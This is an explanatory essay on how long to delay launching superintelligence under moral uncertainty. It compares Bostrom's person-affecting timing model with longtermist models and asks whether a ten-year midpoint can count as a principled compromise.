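# Is an intermediate pace for AI a principled compromise or an arbitrary midpoint?

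## How long a delay does each view favour?

Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform people at practically every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, though several large companies are openly trying. Those who expect them to succeed hope it will bring cures for most diseases, perhaps even for ageing. Many of the same people fear that it could escape human control and kill everyone. Waiting would allow more time for safety research, which can lower that danger, but people would keep dying in the meantime, some of whom would have lived had the cures come sooner.

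How long to wait depends partly on how dangerous a system would be today and how quickly the danger shrinks, and partly on whose lives count. A person-affecting view holds that what matters is how an act affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. The philosopher Elliott Thornley explains the appeal of such views by noting that if a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, then, other things equal, no existing person is worse off. A longtermist view holds that the value of the whole future, including people who may never exist, dominates the choice. The people still to come could outnumber the living many times over, so a launch that kills everyone would destroy far more than the lives of those who die in it.

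People who agree on every fact about AI can still be unsure which of these views is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they call a person's degree of belief in a moral view, from 0 to 1, her credence in it. Thornley argues in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that anyone who raises her credence in the total view (on which a population's value is the sum of the welfare in all its lives) should also shift her efforts towards ensuring humanity's long-term survival.

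A launch date is harder to divide between moral views than effort is. Launch here means the moment when somebody deploys superintelligence, treated for simplicity as a single event, so it can't happen early for one view and late for another. A view's favoured delay is the one it ranks highest given the facts assumed. Suppose this is under a year on the person-affecting view and about thirty years on the longtermist view, and a government that takes both seriously settles on ten. Ten years is a bounded delay because it has a stated end, unlike a permanent ban. It is also an intermediate delay, longer than one favoured delay and shorter than the other. Does anything justify it apart from its being in between? Philosophers have proposed several rules for acting under moral uncertainty, but applying any of them requires first working out each view's favoured delay.

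### The cost of waiting for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how long a delay the person-affecting view favours. He argues that humanity's position is closer to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation than to a game of Russian roulette, because refusing is also fatal, only more slowly. Currently, 170,000 people die every day.

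Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average (a global life expectancy of roughly 73, less a median age of a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% is the break-even point for average life expectancy on these assumptions, and Bostrom has since told readers that he does not call that level of risk acceptable.

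Real decision makers can also wait, and the next model adds time. Before launch, everyone faces the same constant yearly death rate, m0 = 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate drops to m1 = 1/1400, or about 0.07%. Catastrophe risk, the probability that launch kills everyone, starts at p0 and shrinks as safety work proceeds. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk after t years is p0·e^(−r·t). With p0 = 20% and g = 10%, the risk is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The expected remaining life-years of a person alive today, if launch comes after a delay of t years, are then

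E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first term is a person's expected years of life during the wait. For a short wait it is nearly t, since few people die. The second term multiplies the chance of still being alive at launch, the chance that launch goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

To find the best t, compare the gain and the loss from waiting slightly longer when the current risk is p. Waiting raises the chance of a good launch at the rate r·p, and each bit of that chance is worth 1,400 years. It also exposes people to ordinary death at the rate m0, and those who die lose a (1 − p) chance at the 1,400 years. Finally it adds some ordinary life, year for year. The three balance when p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), and solving for the date gives Bostrom's formula:

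t* = (1/r) · ln( p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1) )

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The result can be read as a stopping rule. At 10% yearly progress, launching becomes better than waiting once the risk falls to 18.6%, whatever the initial risk.

That threshold explains the pattern in the delays that Bostrom tabulates. Some of them are:

| Yearly safety progress | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
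|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless and fast progress makes long waiting unnecessary, so the long delays mostly sit in the region between, with a high initial risk. (When the initial risk is extreme, even very slow progress can justify decades.)

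Bostrom then varies the assumptions. With 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the basic model gives a delay of 8.1 months. Discounting future life by 3% a year lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch at once, and if extra years matter less the more of them a person has, the delay becomes 1.1 years. In a richer version, where safety work speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, the best choice is a short pause at that stage. These delays are all short for a risk of about one in five, but with an initial risk of 50% they range from 6.7 to 11.3 years.

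The averages obscure a conflict among the living, which Bostrom also discusses. The old and the sick can't wait as long as the young. When different death rates are put into his formula, the favoured delay in the same case is about four years for someone with 60 expected years left and zero for someone with 20.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply set the launch date, and he lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong, such as a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban. In a preamble to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on the forum LessWrong, he says he had planned a second analysis, from the impersonal standpoint that counts possible future people, but dropped it to keep the text from getting longer. He adds that it might never get done, and that anyone who wants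 to know the best date all things considered would need to take impersonal considerations into account too.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doesn't accept that Bostrom settles the matter by saying he is merely adopting one perspective. He calls that statement "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets an author argue for speed and disown the conclusion when somebody objects. Bostrom's earlier work shaped Haggstrom's own thinking about AI, and Bostrom's paper dismayed him. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they postpone, and that Bostrom should answer for his choice.

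Some of these objections are about presentation, but one about people's preferences has more bearing on the numbers. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version, pointed out that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy life-years misses. They want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom makes the same point and guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. Another commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. How much weight living people give to a future without them seems to be an open empirical question.

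The result depends a good deal on whether people would make sacrifices for future generations. One commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model to see what happens if people will give up 10% of their life expectancy for that purpose. With 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the delay goes from 8 months to 11 years, and the person who accepts it still expects about 1,008 years of life. Every delay in Bostrom's table of basic results grew by at least four years. (The commenter also found a misprint in that table. For 95% initial risk and 1% yearly progress, it gives 14.3 years instead of the formula's 31.4.) The exercise doesn't show that people would make the sacrifice, but it does show that the eight-month figure assumes a narrow person-affecting view, which counts only the length and quality of existing lives.

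Bostrom's reply to Kulveit concedes much of this. He would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be a component of a more plausible, more complicated view, or a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which delegates for different moral theories settle what to do. He considers working out each component separately a reasonable way to begin. A critic called the stance sociopathic and observed that the same reasoning would have had earlier generations gamble everything on faint hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments usually act on something narrower still, since they care little even about living people in other countries. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic seems right on that point, because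 the basic model puts no value on anyone who comes later.

Haggstrom wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anybody launches, and finds it shocking that the paper doesn't mention consent. Kulveit similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own say. Bostrom answered that one can analyse how different choices would affect people's interests without taking a position on who ought to choose. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand, because a delay can be correct on a view's own terms even if nobody has the authority to impose it.

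In Bostrom's basic model, the best launch date does not keep receding. One commenter worried that it would: if waiting three years is best today, waiting three years will be best again next year, since the calculation always covers whoever is then alive. But next year's catastrophe risk is lower, and launch becomes best as soon as the risk falls to the threshold. Another commenter objected, with good reason, that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life greatly without superintelligence. He does model a steep fall in the death rate, m0, and agrees that it would lengthen the best delay, but he attaches no probability to it. The whole case for hurrying depends on m0, so anything likely to reduce m0 weakens it. Bostrom remarked in the same discussion that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting perspective would favour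 a much slower pace.

### The longtermist side

Bostrom also helped build the case for patience. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by his later summary, shows that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best from the impersonal standpoint if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, each equally valuable. A ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of its value. Raising the chance of getting that future by one percentage point would gain one part in a hundred, enough to justify a delay of up to ten million years. In a 2013 paper, which Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom put the expected value of cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point at no less than a hundred times that of a million human lives. Haggstrom was also uneasy about this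 argument, and wrote in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* that he did not want politicians to take it literally.

Even if a longtermist loses little by waiting, there is a reason to launch eventually, because the world is dangerous without superintelligence too. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end the human future during the wait, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent them. Background risk is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from causes other than the launch. By Bostrom's account, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) trades this risk, which accumulates for as long as the world waits, against the one-off risk of the launch. In the model, it is best to wait while the probability of a successful launch grows by a larger fraction each year than the background risk, and to launch when the two rates are equal.

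With Bostrom's assumption about how catastrophe risk declines, and a constant background risk h, the chance of a surviving future is

V(t) = e^(−h·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))

The first factor is the chance that nothing else destroys humanity before launch, and the second is the chance that launch goes well. V(t) is highest when the catastrophe risk has fallen to h/(h + r), which happens after

t = (1/r) · ln( p0·(h + r)/h )

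years, or at once if the risk is already that low. The length of the delay doesn't appear as a cost in its own right. Following the argument of 2003, a few decades are too small a share of the future to register.

This formula for the best delay matches the person-affecting one if h replaces m0 and the tiny m1 is dropped. So the two views differ here over which deaths count as losing what matters. For people now alive, each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of losing everything superintelligence might have given them. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1%, that yearly chance is 25 times smaller. If an old woman dies a month before launch, the loss is perhaps 1,400 years on the person-affecting view, but V(t) doesn't change.

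The formula for V(t) also gives a reason against a permanent ban. With any constant background risk above zero, V(t) approaches zero as t grows, so even a dangerous launch is eventually better than never launching. That conclusion relies on two generous simplifications. V(t) treats all surviving futures as equally good, whereas a longtermist might care a great deal about who controls the superintelligence and for what purpose. It also assumes that safety work can bring the catastrophe risk arbitrarily close to zero, given time. If part of the risk is irreducible, there is less to gain from a long wait.

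### A worked example

This example uses an initial catastrophe risk of 20%, yearly safety progress of 10%, and a background risk of 0.1% a year. The first two values match a cell in Bostrom's table. Nobody has measured any of the three, so the numbers are illustrative. The arithmetic is this report's own and is worth recomputing from the formulas above.

The person-affecting view then favours a delay of about 8 months, and the longtermist view a delay of about 29 years. Launching after 8 months would still carry an 18.6% risk of killing everyone, compared with just under 1% after 29 years.

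| Delay (years) | Catastrophe risk at launch | E(t): expected life-years per person now alive | V(t): chance of a surviving future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1,120.0 | 80.0% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% | 1,120.8 | 81.4% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 1,094.3 | 87.8% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 1,023.1 | 92.1% |
| 15 | 4.1% | 935.1 | 94.5% |
| 29 | 0.9% | 692.3 | 96.2% |

The person-affecting curve is almost flat at the start. Waiting eight months gains less than one expected life-year over launching immediately, out of more than 1,100, because an initial risk of 20% is only just above the 18.6% threshold. A five-year delay loses about 26 life-years, or 2.4% of the maximum. The losses then grow quickly, reaching 38% of the maximum for a 29-year delay, mostly because, in the model, more than half of the people now alive would have died by then.

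The longtermist curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. The first five years of delay raise the chance of a surviving future by nearly 8 percentage points. Extending the delay from 15 to 29 years adds less than 2 points and reduces each living person's expected lifespan by about 243 years. But E(t) is measured in years and V(t) is a probability, and neither formula gives a rate for trading one against the other.

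The 29-year estimate is also less certain than the 8-month one because it depends heavily on the background risk, for which there are no data comparable to the life tables used for m0. If the background risk is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the longtermist's favoured delay falls to about 8 years. If it is 0.01%, the delay rises to about 51 years.

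## What makes a compromise principled?

The government in the example chose ten years, and so far the only argument for ten is that it lies between eight months and 29 years. Calling the choice a compromise adds little to that argument, because people use the word for almost any middle position. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, and they disagree about whether there is ever a moral reason to compromise.

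### Compromise and its neighbours

Parties to a compromise still disagree, but they accept less than they wanted because a continued quarrel could hurt them both. People who reach a consensus end up believing the same thing, which for Zanetti (2011) is why nobody negotiates a consensus. The philosopher Martin Benjamin's *Splitting the Difference* (1990), the first book-length treatment of compromise, asks whether people can compromise without compromising themselves. An encyclopedia entry, *Consensus, Role and Authority of*, credits him with the idea that parties to a compromise defend certain underlying principles while giving way on less central parts of their outlook.

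People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* (Gutmann and Thompson, 2013) calls this finding common ground, and it requires no concessions. The two views on launch would have common ground if the background risk were as high as 2.5% a year. The longtermist view would then favour a delay of about five months, and the person-affecting view would still favour about eight. At 0.1% the favoured delays are 28 years apart, and any agreement has to be what the paper calls a classic compromise, in which every side gives up something valuable but still does better than under the status quo. Its example is the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed loopholes that favoured the wealthy and also cut the top tax rates. Closing the loopholes reflected liberal principles and violated conservative ones, while cutting the rates did the opposite.

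A synthesis replaces both starting points with a new view. Love of All Wisdom's *Synthesis via dialectic* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, warns that a compromise can take the worst from each extreme, whereas a synthesis by definition takes the best. It argues that compromise is essential in practical politics but has no role in philosophy, where the goal is truth. One candidate for a synthesis is the mixed view of someone willing to give up 10% of her life expectancy for future generations. The commenter who rebuilt Bostrom's model for people with this view got a delay of 11 years. That is close to the government's ten, but someone who holds the view concedes nothing by waiting 11 years, because she thinks that delay is best.

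In a capitulation, one side makes all the concessions. After the 1938 Munich agreement transferred the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia to Germany, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that Hitler had demanded one pound at pistol point, then two, and had finally consented to take one pound, seventeen shillings and sixpence. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) takes Churchill to mean that so small a retreat is no concession, but he thinks Munich was a compromise, though a terrible one. Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia, which was not a party to the agreement, and Chamberlain never claimed that anyone had forced him to sign.

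Margalit also distinguishes a weak kind of compromise, which he calls anemic, from a stronger kind, which he calls sanguine. Suppose Abraham wants a burial plot that is worth 450 shekels to him and 200 to its owner, Ephron. Any price in between benefits both, and any such deal is an anemic compromise, even if Abraham pays the full 450. In a sanguine compromise, both sides must make concessions to break a deadlock, without either forcing the other, and show some recognition of the other's point of view. The proverbial version is to meet halfway, at 325, but Margalit asks only that the price be not too far from some central value. By this standard, a nine-month delay would be an agreement between the two views on launch, but hardly a sanguine compromise.

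Some concessions are only cosmetic. In an earlier book, Gutmann and Thompson seemed to suggest that public money for abortions should come only from the taxes of people who support abortion rights. Simon Căbulea May replied in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy* (2005) that opponents' taxes would then have to cover whatever supporters' taxes no longer paid for, so nothing real would change. A pledge to wait six months before launching an AI system that needs six more months of work would also be cosmetic.

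### Two meanings of "principled"

Suppose two villages jointly own a forest. One wants to leave it alone and the other wants to cut it down. In one version, the villagers respect each other, think both views are reasonable, and believe they owe each other a compromise, but they divide the forest along a fold in the map. In another, they can't stand each other and settle only because a lawsuit would ruin them both, but they draw the line carefully, so that one village keeps the oldest trees and the other gets the timber nearest the road.

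People call a compromise principled either because the parties have a moral reason to compromise or because they have a good reason for the terms they settle on. The respectful villagers have a moral reason to compromise but no reason for their boundary, while the hostile villagers have a good reason for their boundary but compromised only out of self-interest. Nachi's *The morality in/of compromise* uses a related distinction between compromise as a process for resolving conflict and compromise as the solution that process is meant to reach.

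May notes that "principled" can also describe a compromise that violates no fundamental principle, one that the parties ought to keep once they have made it, or one they reached by bargaining within moral limits such as democratic rules. South Africa's major parties, for example, agreed before the 1994 election that any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly would be entitled to a cabinet place. May considers that compromise morally acceptable, unlike the American ones of 1820 and 1850, which permitted slavery in Missouri and the New Mexico territory. But a compromise can be acceptable in this sense even if nobody can say why the threshold was 20 seats and not 30, just as a government may be entitled to impose a ten-year delay without having a reason to choose ten years.

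### Is there ever a moral reason to compromise?

May suspects that all compromises are pragmatic, not principled. By his definition, someone makes a moral compromise when, because other people disagree with her, she accepts a position she thinks is morally worse. If they convince her that the position is better, she has corrected her view and isn't compromising. This distinction undercuts a common defence of the middle, that the truth probably lies between the two sides. If it does, each side should move to the middle because that position is best, and by May's definition the move would be a correction rather than a compromise.

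May's example is Jane, a politician who favours legal, publicly funded abortion and whose party has just won a decisive majority. Had she lacked the votes, she might have needed to compromise to achieve anything. May calls that a pragmatic reason, and says such reasons are sometimes the weightiest moral reasons a politician has. He asks whether she owes her opponents any concession when she doesn't need their support, and he rejects four arguments that she does.

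One argument is that abortion is a complex question and Jane may be wrong. May answers that the compromisers may be wrong too, since a halfway policy is no more certain than the positions on either side of it. Doubt gives Jane no reason to change her position until somebody shows her a mistake. Another argument is that compromise shows respect, but Jane can show respect by taking her opponents' arguments seriously and working with them on other matters. A third is that a democracy should accommodate all its citizens. May agrees that it should include them in its deliberations, but denies that every policy must partly reflect everyone's opinion. The last argument is that terms binding on everybody should be acceptable to everybody. May cites John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", without knowing their own social position or ethical beliefs. May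 says terms chosen that way could be fair and still be unacceptable to some reasonable people.

Several philosophers have replied to May. Daniel Weinstock, in *On the possibility of principled moral compromise* (2013), argues that by compromising we show respect for people we have reason to regard as our epistemic peers (roughly, people as likely as we are to be right) and admit our limits as moral reasoners. It isn't clear that this answers May. If a peer's disagreement is evidence against my view, I should become less sure of it, which is a step towards correcting it. If it isn't evidence, May can repeat that there are other ways to show respect.

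Kappel (2017), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, questions May's distinction between the merits of a position and the reasons for yielding on it. He argues that when people disagree over policy, reasons to compromise can become a larger part of what makes a position best, all things considered. Andersen, in *What does morality require when we disagree?*, holds that we have a principled moral reason to accept democratic decisions we disagree with, which is possible only if disagreement can change which political position is right, all things considered. If it can, it can also provide a principled reason to compromise.

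Andersen's argument seems the strongest of these, because May accepts that people can be committed in principle to majority rule. But Andersen groups compromise with voting, delegation to experts and coin tosses, and a reason to accept the result of some procedure in that group is not yet a reason to choose compromise over the others.

May's doubt also applies less directly to the government in the example than to Jane, because she has made up her mind and the government is unsure which moral view is right. If an intermediate delay turns out to be best once the government has weighed its credences and the risks of error, then choosing it isn't a compromise in May's sense. He leaves room for this by telling people who are unsure to adopt the position that the available considerations, including risk, support best. He denies that the compromise is automatically the safer bet. Two factions with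 firm and opposite convictions, by contrast, may have only pragmatic reasons to settle. Those reasons would be strong if neither faction could set the launch date alone. Settling might still be hard. Gutmann and Thompson cite survey evidence that people are less open to compromise on the issues they consider most important.

### Interests, principles and rotten terms

*Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury's well-known book on negotiation, distinguishes a position, which is what someone demands, from an interest, which is why they demand it. In one example, two people in a library quarrel over a window. One wants it open for fresh air and the other wants it shut to avoid the draught. The librarian opens a window in the next room, which suits them both. Otherwise they would have haggled indefinitely over how wide to open the first window.

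"Launch within a year" and "wait thirty years" are positions, and the interest behind the person-affecting view's preference for an early launch is in preventing the deaths that occur during the wait. If ordinary medicine halved the yearly death rate to 1.25%, Bostrom's formula would give a favoured delay of about 6.6 years instead of eight months, and the gap between the two views would shrink without either side conceding anything. Margalit makes a similar point about redescribing a dispute. He thinks that if Jews and Muslims agreed to treat their conflict over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem as a question of who uses the site, rather than who is sovereign over it, they would already have taken the main step towards a compromise.

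Some philosophers distrust compromise on matters of principle. Carrie Menkel-Meadow, who writes on the ethics of negotiation, quotes David Luban's warning that whoever negotiates treats her principles as "mere interests" and emerges compromised. Gutmann and Thompson reply, in effect, that a ban on compromising principles would rule out too many good agreements. People rarely realise their principles in full even when they don't compromise. Gutmann and Thompson accept that a classic compromise almost always contradicts itself somewhere, which was the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection to halfway laws. They say that anyone who tests each outcome against a coherent theory of justice will reject nearly every compromise. For launch dates, their position seems right, at least about principles, since each view ranks every possible delay and neither treats a particular number of years as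 non-negotiable.

Some terms are unacceptable however the parties reached them. Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a political order that rests on systematic cruelty and humiliation, usually of people who have no part in the agreement. He first says we must avoid such compromises come what may, then admits this is an overstatement, because a rotten compromise may be the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. According to Commonweal's review of his later book on the subject, he also came to regard some inhuman regimes as more acceptable partners than others. The limits remain contested, and Wendt (2024) rejects attempts to derive them from the value of integrity or from what people can publicly justify.

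Waiting for superintelligence is neither cruelty nor humiliation, so even a very long delay isn't rotten by Margalit's definition. A related requirement of his is more relevant to delay. The framers of the US constitution might have excused their compromise on slavery by hoping that the union would hasten abolition, but Margalit argues that abolition would have had to be in prospect within a generation. He rejects any scheme that treats the living as a "desert generation", like the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. The constitution let the slave trade continue for twenty years, which he thinks pushed this requirement to its limit.

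In the worked example, more than half of the people now alive would die during a 29-year delay and about 22% during a ten-year one. The parallel with Margalit is loose, because he is talking about people who suffer cruelty at others' hands. But someone with a person-affecting view might have a similar complaint about a long delay, apart from the number of life-years lost. A longtermist could make the opposite complaint, that an early launch puts every later generation at risk for the sake of this one.

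### Four tests for a delay

The following list is this report's own, though each test draws on the writers above.

1. Each view prefers the delay to what would happen without an agreement.
2. No available alternative is better for both views.
3. The length responds to what each view stands to lose, and not to the units of measurement or to how extreme the opening positions were.
4. People could state the rule that yields the length, and accept it, before knowing whom it favours.

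The tests concern the terms of a compromise between two moral views. They don't establish that anyone has the authority to impose the delay, so they don't meet Haggstrom's demand for consent.

For Gutmann and Thompson, the key question about any compromise is whether it improves on the status quo, which includes whatever results from political inaction. With superintelligence, nobody knows what would happen without an agreement, and whether a ten-year delay is an improvement depends on the answer. If nobody would ever launch, people now alive could expect 40 more years on average and the chance of a surviving future would fall towards zero, so a ten-year delay would be better on both views. If a developer would otherwise launch tomorrow, no agreement is better on the person-affecting view (1,120 expected life-years, compared with 1,023 after ten years), which gives no reason to accept a delay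 longer than about 16 months. The test therefore rules out capitulation, even to a number that looks sensible. It does little to settle which of the remaining delays to choose, just as Abraham and Ephron would both gain from any price between 200 and 450 shekels.

A compromise fails a test of efficiency if some alternative is better for both views. Economists use a slightly stricter standard, Pareto optimality, which also excludes a delay if an alternative is better for one view and no worse for the other. A 40-year delay fails the first test because 29 years is better on both views. Tossing a coin between the two favoured delays also fails. The toss gives each living person about 907 expected life-years and humanity an 88.8% chance of a surviving future, while a fixed delay of ten years gives 1,023 life-years and 92.1%. Yet the toss is a fair procedure, and Andersen lists it beside compromise.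 A delay that a stronger party dictated could pass, because the test doesn't measure how the gains are divided.

The test about length and loss is meant to catch arbitrary terms. Margalit's midpoint of 325 shekels depends on what the plot is worth to each man, so Ephron can't raise it by asking for a thousand. But a side can shift the midpoint between opening demands by asking for more. If the longtermists opened with 100 years and the other side with eight months, the halfway point would be about 50 years, far longer than the 29 that the longtermists actually favour. The midpoint also depends on the units, since halfway in years and halfway in catastrophe risk fall on different dates. May has a related complaint that people who praise principled compromise without offering one are engaging in idle rhetoric unless their reasons support specific proposals. A delay can meet this demand and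 still fail the comparison with no agreement, because one side could do better by walking away even if the length reflects both sides' losses exactly.

The requirement that people could accept the rule in advance borrows from Rawls's original position and resembles Fisher and Ury's advice to settle disputes by standards independent of either side's will. It rules out choosing a scale after seeing which date each one gives. If a minister works out the halfway point in years and in risk, then announces that fairness requires whichever date she already preferred, nobody else needs to accept her reason.

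Rawls's device needs adapting before it can be applied to moral views. His parties don't know their ethical beliefs and care only about their share of basic goods, so they would have no stake in either view's success. The device could instead use people who know their moral views but not the facts about AI, such as the initial risk, the speed of safety progress and the background risk. They could agree on a rule before anyone had estimated those numbers or knew what date the rule would produce. Halving the difference in years might well pass that test, because it is simple and neither side could foresee the result. It would still fail the test about units, unless somebody could explain why years are the right thing to halve.

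## Where is the midpoint, and when is it fair to choose it?

The midpoint between two delays depends on the scale used to measure them. In the worked example, the two favoured delays are 0.67 and 29.0 years, and the midpoint in calendar time is 14.8 years. But people often judge waiting times by ratio, so going from one year to two feels like a bigger step than going from 21 to 22. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal steps, the midpoint is the square root of 0.67 × 29.0, or 4.4 years.

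A safety engineer might care less about the date than about the catastrophe risk at launch. The midpoint between the risks at the two favoured delays is 9.8%, and safety work lowers the risk to that level after 6.8 years. Economists might prefer to halve the loss on one view's own terms, by choosing the delay at which that view's measure equals the average of its values at the two favoured delays. That delay is 16.6 years for E(t), the expected life-years of people now alive, and 5.9 years for V(t), the chance of a surviving future.

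| What is halved | Halfway delay (years) | Catastrophe risk at launch | Expected life-years per person now alive | Chance of a surviving future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 14.8 | 4.2% | 938 | 94.4% |
| Logarithm of years | 4.4 | 12.6% | 1,100 | 87.1% |
| Catastrophe risk at launch | 6.8 | 9.8% | 1,072 | 89.6% |
| Expected life-years | 16.6 | 3.5% | 906 | 94.9% |
| Chance of a surviving future | 5.9 | 10.7% | 1,083 | 88.8% |

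None of the five matches the government's ten years. The shortest and longest differ by 12 years, by 194 expected life-years for each person now alive, and by nearly eight percentage points in the chance of a surviving future. A minister could defend any of the five as the middle.

Oddly, in the last two rows, an advocate gets a worse date by measuring the midpoint with her own side's values than with the other side's. Halving the person-affecting view's loss produces the latest date in the table, when the longtermist view already has 91% of what it could gain from waiting. Halving the longtermist view's gain produces a date when the person-affecting view has lost only 9% of what it stands to lose.

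Years are an easily understood scale, and a treaty would state a delay in years. But the disputed years don't all reduce the catastrophe risk equally. The first, just after the eight-month mark, reduces it by 1.9 percentage points, and the last by only 0.1. The logarithmic scale breaks down when one side wants no delay. If the initial risk were 18% instead of 20%, the person-affecting view would favour launching at once. The logarithmic midpoint would then drop from 4.4 years to zero, while the midpoint in years would move only from 14.8 to 14.0. John Nash's bargaining rule gives the same answer whatever units each side uses for its gains, but the result of halving the difference depends on the scale.

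### The midpoint follows the extremes

Even if everybody agreed to count in years, the midpoint would depend on numbers that hardly matter to the delays under discussion. Cutting the background risk from 0.1% to 0.01% a year lengthens the longtermist's favoured delay to about 51 years and moves the midpoint from 14.8 to 25.7 years.

Yet the longtermist value of the intermediate delays barely changes. The chance of a surviving future rises from 92.1% to 92.9% after a ten-year delay, and from 94.5% to 95.7% after a 15-year delay. The peak of the curve has moved, but it is decades away and the curve is nearly flat. The longtermist has a slightly stronger objection than before, since a 15-year delay now falls 3.7 points short of the best achievable chance instead of 1.8. But extending the delay to the new midpoint of 25.7 years would gain only 2.7 points over stopping at 14.8, and each living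 person would lose about 193 expected life-years. If the estimate went the other way, to 1% a year, the midpoint would be 4.3 years.

The scale also affects how far the midpoint moves when one end changes. When the background risk falls to 0.01%, the midpoint in catastrophe risk moves only from 6.8 to 7.2 years, because the risk at launch is already close to zero after 29 years. That is some reason to prefer the risk scale to the calendar, for anyone who thinks a compromise shouldn't depend heavily on a guess about nuclear war in the 2070s.

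An advocate who expects the government to split the difference also has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose each side names a number of years to wait before launch and the government takes the average. If longtermists want 29 years and expect the other side to ask for eight months, they should ask for about 57. The other side can't exaggerate as much, because the earliest launch it can ask for is today, or zero years. If it asks for zero, the longtermists ask for 58 and the average is 29, exactly what they wanted, and neither side can do better by changing its number. Capping demands at 50 years would lower the result to 25, still far above the midpoint of what the two sides really favour, which is about 15. If the government uses the midpoint on a logarithmic scale instead, the other side has the advantage, because asking for zero makes the midpoint zero whatever the longtermists ask for.

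A third view makes the midpoint even harder to locate. The person willing to give up 10% of her life expectancy for future generations favours 11 years. If she joins the negotiation, the halfway point between the extremes is still 14.8, the average of the three numbers is 13.6 and the median (the middle one) is 11. If the newcomer favours 100 years instead, the halfway point becomes 50, the average 43 and the median 29. If she favours a permanent ban, there is no halfway point.

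The median at least gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. Longtermists who are already above it can't raise it by asking for more. But it needs at least three parties to work, and it lets whoever is in the middle decide the outcome. It also depends on who counts as a party. If the old (favouring no delay) and the young (favouring about four years) were counted separately alongside the longtermists, the median would be four years and the average 11, even though the facts about AI would not have changed.

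### The case for halving anyway

Splitting the difference is an old practice with decent reasons behind it. When two people have equal claims on something and nothing distinguishes them, neither can justify taking more than half. This argument is strongest when the thing being divided comes in identical pieces, as money does, and the claims really are equal. Neither condition clearly holds for launch dates. Each row of the table treats the two views symmetrically on some scale, so symmetry alone is no reason to prefer one row over another. A government may also not give the two views equal credence. If its credence in the person-affecting view were 80%, a weighted average in years would be 6.3, and the government would have to justify a 50–50 split.

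Halving is also easy to find. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who want to agree often choose an option simply because it stands out and each expects the other to choose it. Such an option, now called a focal point, needn't be fair or efficient. Two people who must meet in a city but can't call each other do well to go to its most famous station, even if it is inconvenient for both.

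Evidence from real bargaining suggests that halfway offers have this kind of pull. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) found that people favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones when haggling over used cars, insurance claims, houses, trade tariffs, eBay goods and auto-rickshaw rides, and on a television game show. The other side was more likely to accept such an offer and less likely to walk away. An earlier version, *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (2021), showed that strategic bargainers can end up splitting the difference, but that many other patterns are just as consistent with strategic behaviour. The researchers interpret the habit as a strong social norm, whether the stakes are high or low.

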